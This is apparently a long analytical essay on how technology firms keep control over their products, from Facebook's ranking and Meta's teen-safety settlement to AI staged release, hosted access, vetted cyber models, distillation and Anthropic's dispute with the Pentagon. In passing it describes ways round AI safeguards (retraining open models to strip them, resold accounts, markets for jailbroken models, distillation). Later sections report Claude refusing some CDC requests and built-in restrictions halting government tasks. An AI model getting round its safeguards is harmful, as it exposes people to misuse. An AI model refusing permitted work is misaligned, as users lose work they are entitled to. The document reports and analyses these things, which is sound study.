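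Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent material were especially common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards attacking opponents because such posts now did better. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that the system expected to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company did this for political and health topics. But according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a significant loss of interactions.

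The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who wanted to expose the company, so they are not a balanced sample of its decisions. Facebook correctly replied that political division in America was much older than its ranking system, but this does not address the narrower complaint that the company knew its formula was rewarding hostile posts and was slow to change it.

The Washington Post reported that in September 2020 Facebook made one of the fixes and stopped giving any weight to the "angry" emoji. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were no less active. Staff had been raising concerns about the emoji for years. Commercial pressure cannot explain all of that delay, because the company seems to have overestimated how much the change would hurt its business.

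### Features outlive their inventors' control

Several people who designed familiar features have publicly regretted them. Aza Raskin, who devised infinite scroll in 2006, has said that it keeps people looking at their screens far longer than they need to. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, told The Guardian in 2017 that he had restricted his own use of social media. Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009, compared it in 2019 to handing a four-year-old a loaded weapon.

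By then none of them had any say over the features. Infinite scroll was a simple idea that other companies could copy, and the two buttons belonged to Rosenstein's and Wetherell's former employers.

Before the 2020 election, Twitter experimented with making retweeting harder by prompting people to add their own comment when they shared a post. Sharing fell by 20 per cent overall. But 45 per cent of the extra comments were a single word of approval, so Twitter saw little sign of the reflection it had hoped for and restored the old button in December.

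Decisions like these depend on who is in charge. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within about a month he had dismissed roughly half of its staff, restored Donald Trump's account and stopped enforcing the rules against covid misinformation. He also let anyone buy a blue tick for $8 a month. The tick had previously shown that Twitter had checked the identity of a well-known person or organisation. Within days somebody used a paid tick to pose as the drug company Eli Lilly and announce that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales of the tick and resumed them in December with more checks.

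Musk did keep Community Notes, which Twitter had begun testing in 2021 under another name. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The system suited Musk because he distrusted professional moderators.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed its policies without a change of owner. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a version of Community Notes. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech and resumed recommending political posts, which it had played down since 2021. Zuckerberg said the old system made too many mistakes and amounted to censorship.

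The complaint about mistakes had some basis. Meta reported that wrongful removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, though it also reported small rises in bullying and graphic violence on Facebook. Unlike WhatsApp's encryption, a moderation policy lasts only as long as the managers want it. Meta ended its fact-checking programme after eight years without needing the agreement of users, fact-checkers or the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions.

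### Trials over addictive design

American law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Families, schools and states therefore sued over product design, saying that features including infinite scroll, notifications and recommendations had made children addicted.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before. The Los Angeles award was only $6 million, but the case was a test for many similar claims. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July.

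The states had more influence on the design. On 18 August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

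The terms apply only in the United States. Users under 18 are limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift these restrictions. The apps must hide the number of likes, silence notifications during school hours and offer a feed that is not personalised. The Illinois Attorney General adds that the apps must impose a pause after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

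JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that most of the obligations last ten years, an independent auditor can inspect Meta's systems and data, and the courts can enforce or change the terms. Zuckerberg therefore cannot end the two-hour limit with an announcement, the way he could end fact-checking. The money matters less than these terms, because even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, comes to less than one per cent a year of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

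Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the trial's first witness, called the deal a milestone but objected that it lets Meta define harm. In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), he compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes. He wanted Meta to address what its system recommends to teenagers, since a child who stops after two hours may still have spent them looking at harmful posts. The optional unpersonalised feed addresses this problem only for users who choose it.

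### Paying states to regulate competitors

A teenager who reaches the daily limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes this point and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The settlement also gives the states a financial reason to press Meta's competitors for similar commitments. According to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), Meta will pay at least $12 billion, and another $5 billion if the states obtain those commitments. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its rivals. A month later, TikTok reached a similar settlement with Alabama, under which it will pay $116.2 million at first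 and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

Meta fairly argues that a limit on one app achieves little if children move to another. Common rules would also make restraint less risky, because no company would lose users to a competitor with looser limits. But the bounty rewards the states for spreading terms that Meta negotiated. An attorney general who thinks those terms are too weak, or badly suited to YouTube, now has a financial reason to accept them. Like Ford's warnings about farm conversions, Meta's demand for a common standard may also protect its market.

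The settlement did not cover claims by individuals or schools. Jury selection began on 28 October for a second trial in Los Angeles, in which Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was a defendant for the first time. Meta settled two days later, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled the next Monday. These settlements avoided another verdict, so the appeals from the March case may give higher courts their best opportunity to decide how far companies are liable for addictive design.

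### Age limits

Australia has set a minimum age instead of prescribing how the apps should work. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law does not punish children or parents. Because it covers most of the big platforms, children have fewer other platforms to switch to than they would under a limit on Meta alone.

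Both approaches depend on knowing who is a child. Meta already used AI to look for users who lied about their age, but the AI often missed them. Under the American settlement, Meta must use stronger checks, with audits and targets for how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. If it removes a user for being under 13, it must also check the ages of that user's friends.

In January 2026 the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. This shows that the companies could find many young users once the law gave them a reason to. But the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have had several accounts, and some will have opened new ones with a false age or borrowed a parent's.

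## AI models: staged release, licences and hosted access

An AI company can choose whether to keep the kind of control over its models that a social media company has over its service. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, even if its developer objects.

Companies keep some models for their own staff and sell hosted access to other models. A hosted model's file stays on computers the company controls, and customers send requests through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). With open weights, the company publishes the file for anyone to download. The choice between these options affects four of the ways a developer can shape a model's later use.

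| Lever | Kept inside | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hides the weights and, for a time, what the model can do | Hides the weights, but customers can study the answers | Lost for the weights, though the training data may stay private |
| Licensing | Not needed | A contract, which the company can enforce by closing the account | A licence, which the company can enforce only by finding the user and suing |
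| Design | The company can change anything | The company can tighten safeguards at any time | Users can retrain the model to remove safeguards |
| Control of supply | Complete, unless someone steals the file | Continues with every request | Ends with the first download |

### GPT-2 and the outsiders who copied it

In early 2019 most AI researchers routinely published their models. On 14 February OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, released only a 124-million-parameter version of its new model, GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and abuse. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and could continue a few lines of a news story for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between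 releases, it studied how people used the smaller models. It called this approach "staged release".

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs the GPT-2 episode partly from 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior member of OpenAI remembered people telling him not to release the model before the 2018 American midterm elections. OpenAI's staff weren't sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they expected later models to be, and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before it mattered.

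The plan depended on restraint from everyone else who could build such a model. OpenAI had published its method, the training text came from public web pages, and the computing power cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news. The team kept its largest version off the internet but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked. The lead author vetted these researchers by searching for their names on Google. He thought secrecy was more dangerous than release, because researchers needed the models to build detectors.

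In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy explained the risks to him but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that the field needed a habit of letting people be cautious. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.

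In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University published a model about as good. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September.

Google had given Leahy and the Brown students free computing. According to one of the students, the company wanted research papers that would show off its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. The students used about $500,000 worth, though one of them thought a frugal attempt could have cost less than $10,000. American biologists had followed the recombinant DNA rules partly because their funders required it, whereas these students' sponsor gained from the copying.

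Other companies were more cooperative. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models in deference to OpenAI, and Nvidia published the code but not the weights for a model five times the size of GPT-2. Shevlane points out that a company can block a release and employs people who worry about bad publicity, while a university has little power to stop its researchers from publishing.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success, because a comparable model took about four to seven months to become available to malicious users. The delay probably prevented little harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72).

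### The case for structured access

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. From June 2020, OpenAI let approved customers use it through an API but did not let anyone download it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds on this practice to make a general argument for hosting.

A model is both information and a tool. Shevlane argues that a developer can't allow only good uses by publishing only some of the information, because users will have either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Because the chatbot DialoGPT might say offensive things, Microsoft researchers published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find replacements online.

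Hosting lets people use the tool without obtaining the information. The developer can then apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, vetting customers and limiting how many requests each may send. It also needs modification and reproduction controls, to keep users from escaping these limits by altering or copying the model. If a capability proves harmful, the developer can withdraw it. Hosting eases the Collingridge dilemma because the developer can still change the limits easily after the effects become clear.

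Structured access has several weaknesses. A customer can train a copy on the model's answers. A small laboratory may not be able to afford to run a hosted service, so Shevlane suggests a shared organisation that would host models for many developers. Monitoring means examining what customers write, which many will want to keep private.

The most serious objection is that hosting gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say over what others do. He also doubts that the weak would gain most from unrestricted AI, since an employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. These are reasonable points, but until somebody else sets the rules, hosting leaves the decisions to a company that makes money from selling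 access.

### Licences on open weights

A developer who publishes weights can still attach conditions. In its licence for GPT-2, OpenAI asked people to use the model "responsibly" but didn't define the word, and Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce the licence. Salesforce asked users of its model not to promote violence, hate or environmental destruction, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

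Later licences were more serious. In 2022 the developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion used "responsible AI licences", which list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions. The Stable Diffusion licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer had no way to do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

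In February 2023, Meta offered the first version of its Llama models only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. That July it published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only its largest rivals. A separate usage policy banned many applications, including weapons, espionage and military use.

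In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Llama 2 to build a tool called ChatBIT for military intelligence work. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It is unclear whether the army ever put the tool into service. Days later Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

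The case came to light because the researchers had published a paper about their work. A user who publishes nothing is much harder to catch, since a downloaded model sends no reports to its developer. The Broad Institute can demand annual reports from companies that license its CRISPR patents, but Meta doesn't know who most users of its models are. Even when a developer identifies an offender, it may have to sue in a foreign court, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Even if a court ordered the offender to stop, nobody could recall the copies already made.

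Users can also avoid Llama's terms by choosing another model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that forbids no particular use. Some American companies have turned to Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Members of Congress have proposed barring Chinese models from government use.

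### Bans, borders and resold accounts

A company that hosts its model can see at least some misuse. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it closes, and by October 2025 it had counted more than 40 networks of offenders, including propagandists and state-backed hackers. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

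Dangerous customers are getting harder to recognise. In a study of misuse on its own service, Anthropic found that the techniques people asked about were the best sign of the highest-risk users. It expects this sign to become less useful as attackers build software that uses a model to carry out the stages of an attack one after another. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may deliberately use others. A fall in bans could therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have moved to a model nobody monitors.

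Companies also restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Resellers help users get around these limits. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests from users the companies would refuse. SpaceX had a similar problem identifying users in Ukraine, where a Starlink terminal's identifier did not show which army was using it. An AI company can close a resold account when it finds one, but the reseller can open another. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell models whose safeguards have been defeated.

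### Vetted access to hacking skills

In 2026 AI companies became stricter about which customers could use their models, because the models were now very good at finding flaws in software. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, nearly 50 partners took part at first, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. The participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not expect to keep such tools from attackers for good, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

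A week later OpenAI expanded a programme meant to admit far more people. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, partly through automated identity checks. Those who passed further checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests and could analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models do to checking who uses them.

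OpenAI still blocks vetted users from tasks such as stealing passwords and deploying malware, because an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends. It also requires these users to protect their accounts against theft. It may also limit access where it can't see what customers are doing, for instance when they reach the model through another company's platform.

By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

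Restricting a model's skills through safeguards lets millions of people use it for other things, but if the safeguards failed, all of them would have access to the restricted skills. Anthropic has little choice if it wants to sell its newest models widely, because they soon match the ones it restricted earlier. In its test of rediscovering known software flaws, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

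A government can also use a company's control over access. Earlier in 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations only after the government approved. Similarly, in 2013 the government could demand Lavabit's encryption key because the company held it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the company wanted to restrict the government.

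### Distillation

Some of the misuse that hosted services find hardest to stop looks much like ordinary use. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher:

1. The developer collects a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to make those answers more likely, by minimising

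L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives that answer. Developers use the same formula to train models on human writing. The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights.

Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, training the cheaper models on the large models' answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. A limit on each account would have done little to stop them, because the average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

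In their advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said all six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had saved them time and money.

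China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

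The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. Their complaint is mainly about how the companies got access and what they took, so a general defence of the technique does not answer it. But the Chinese charge of a double standard has some force, since American companies trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

Distillation may have helped these companies as much as the agencies claim, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the gains would last once American companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

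Distillation weakens use conditions even if the student model is worse than its teacher. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which makes skills that an American company had offered only under contract available without a contract.

### How much time a restriction buys

If a comparable open model will appear in six months, a company that restricts its own model can delay misuse by six months at most. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag between the best closed and open models at about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, though the two estimates used different measures.

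Observers disagree about how long the delay lasted for Mythos. Eighty days after Anthropic announced the preview, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had already caught up. In July, Axios reported more cautiously that open models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading American models.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they need four months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. If an open model with the same skill appears after six months, they finish with two months to spare. If it appears after three, attackers have a month to exploit the flaws that are still unfixed. Resold access to the restricted model could remove the delay.

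Companies can repeat the restriction with each new model, which may keep defenders' tools a few months ahead of attackers' as long as open models lag behind restricted ones. But this does not limit how capable attackers can eventually become, because open models keep improving too.

Many attackers don't need the best model. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency found that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Vetting customers doesn't restrict access to open models, and illegal resellers exist to get round it.

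The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Restricting the most capable models had done little about the old flaws that organisations had left open, but these findings suggest it had not failed at its main purpose, which was to keep attackers from using newly discovered flaws before anyone could fix them.

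A few months may help less in biology, the other field in which Anthropic limits its models. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but the first covid vaccines took most of a year to develop and approve, and much longer to reach most of the world.

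## Anthropic's use terms and the US Department of Defense

Identity checks can keep a hosted model away from customers a company distrusts, but the US Department of Defense had already been using Anthropic's models for two years when the two clashed over terms of use. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude for most military work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed.

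### Terms that Anthropic could not enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the use of AI across the department. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which neither side disputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

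The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence gathering, but always included the two bans. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans, and Lin called its usage policy "a purely contractual limit". On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only gave each prompt a risk score. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the department or one of its contractors, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour,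 Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies would test before approving.

Anthropic had not published Claude's weights, but it had little more control over Claude on the Pentagon's systems than Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama. Anthropic did know who the customer was, though, and could refuse to supply the next model.

Training gave Anthropic some influence over deployed models. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and a copy keeps that training wherever it runs. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But trained refusals are poorly suited to enforcing a ban on mass surveillance, because a request to summarise phone records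 may look the same whether the police are investigating one murder or watching a whole city.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

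Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Lin found that these private talks stayed respectful. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

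Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

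On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet the next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Within days of the designation, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that each let the department exclude a technology supplier to protect national security. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under one of them, section 4713. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a supplier has 60 days to petition that court. Anthropic challenged the decision under the other law, section 3252, in Lin's court in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement.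 It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
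| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Position in November 2026 | Judgment for Anthropic | Judgment for the department, with a rehearing petition pending |

Both designations were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said that the section 3252 designation still allowed military contractors to use Claude in work for other customers. They said contractors could also use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

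### The department's case

A commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. People can disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance", and a supplier that can insist on its own interpretation might raise that disagreement during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

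Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position, but someone could share this concern without wanting either of the forbidden uses. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It wanted the law, and officials answerable to voters, to set the limits. The British government makes a similar argument in its dispute with Apple over encryption.

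The department also argued that it could not trust Anthropic inside its systems. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers instead emphasised the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version in a way that tests would miss. Two of the three appeal judges seemed sympathetic to the government at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

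But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's opaque model. It therefore had to show that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors. Openly refusing a contract term does not show that a supplier would secretly sabotage its product.

Concern about a supplier's veto is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so. Soon after Hegseth acted, Lawfare similarly accepted that Claude raised questions of reliability but concluded that he had gone beyond what the law allowed. The department answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with Claude inside a subcontractor's product. This was its best reason for using a special power, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules restricted subcontractors.

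### Anthropic's case

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's training and testing had convinced the company that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic was well placed to know its model's faults. But the department also tested the models, and this argument would justify the ban only until Claude improved.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was more lasting. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. An "any lawful use" term gives little protection where the law has not kept up. The usual answer is that Congress, not a company, should fix the law. But Anthropic was not asking to decide what the government could do with other suppliers' products, and it repeatedly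 offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The company also said that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. Google had dropped its own pledge against AI weapons a year earlier.

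### The first rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers.

A&O Shearman noted that the section 4713 designation remained in effect. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were more worried about managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had won its first ruling in California but had not regained a secure place in the military supply chain.

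Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also ruled that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly over a contract.

Lin found that the department had ignored several safeguards in its own procedures. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered or why they would not work. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it on the first business day after Hegseth announced the decision, which suggests that the assessment had little influence on it.

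### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for its view of the risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and he cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation.

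Lin had given much less weight to similar evidence. The CDC had been using the wrong version of Claude, and nothing suggested that Anthropic had acted maliciously. The dispute over a military operation was based on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Before the department punished Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to the use in question.

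The courts also disagreed about the motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without being punished, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered that the terms had been in force for two years without causing a security concern, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

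Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it explains less about why the government went so far beyond ending a contract. That question mattered more in California, where Anthropic was challenging the government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from every military contractor. The D.C. Circuit was deciding only on the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, under a more broadly worded law. These differences make the two outcomes easier to reconcile, but the judges still disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

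Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had told the May hearing she saw no evidence of maliciousness and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that she thought Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. This appears to be a mistake, perhaps a missing "not", since that finding would have supported the majority.

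The dispute over section 4713 is largely about how broadly to read "manipulate". A developer that trains a model to refuse a task has, in a loose sense, manipulated how it operates. But the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggest that Congress was thinking of attackers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's discussions showed what threats lawmakers had in mind.

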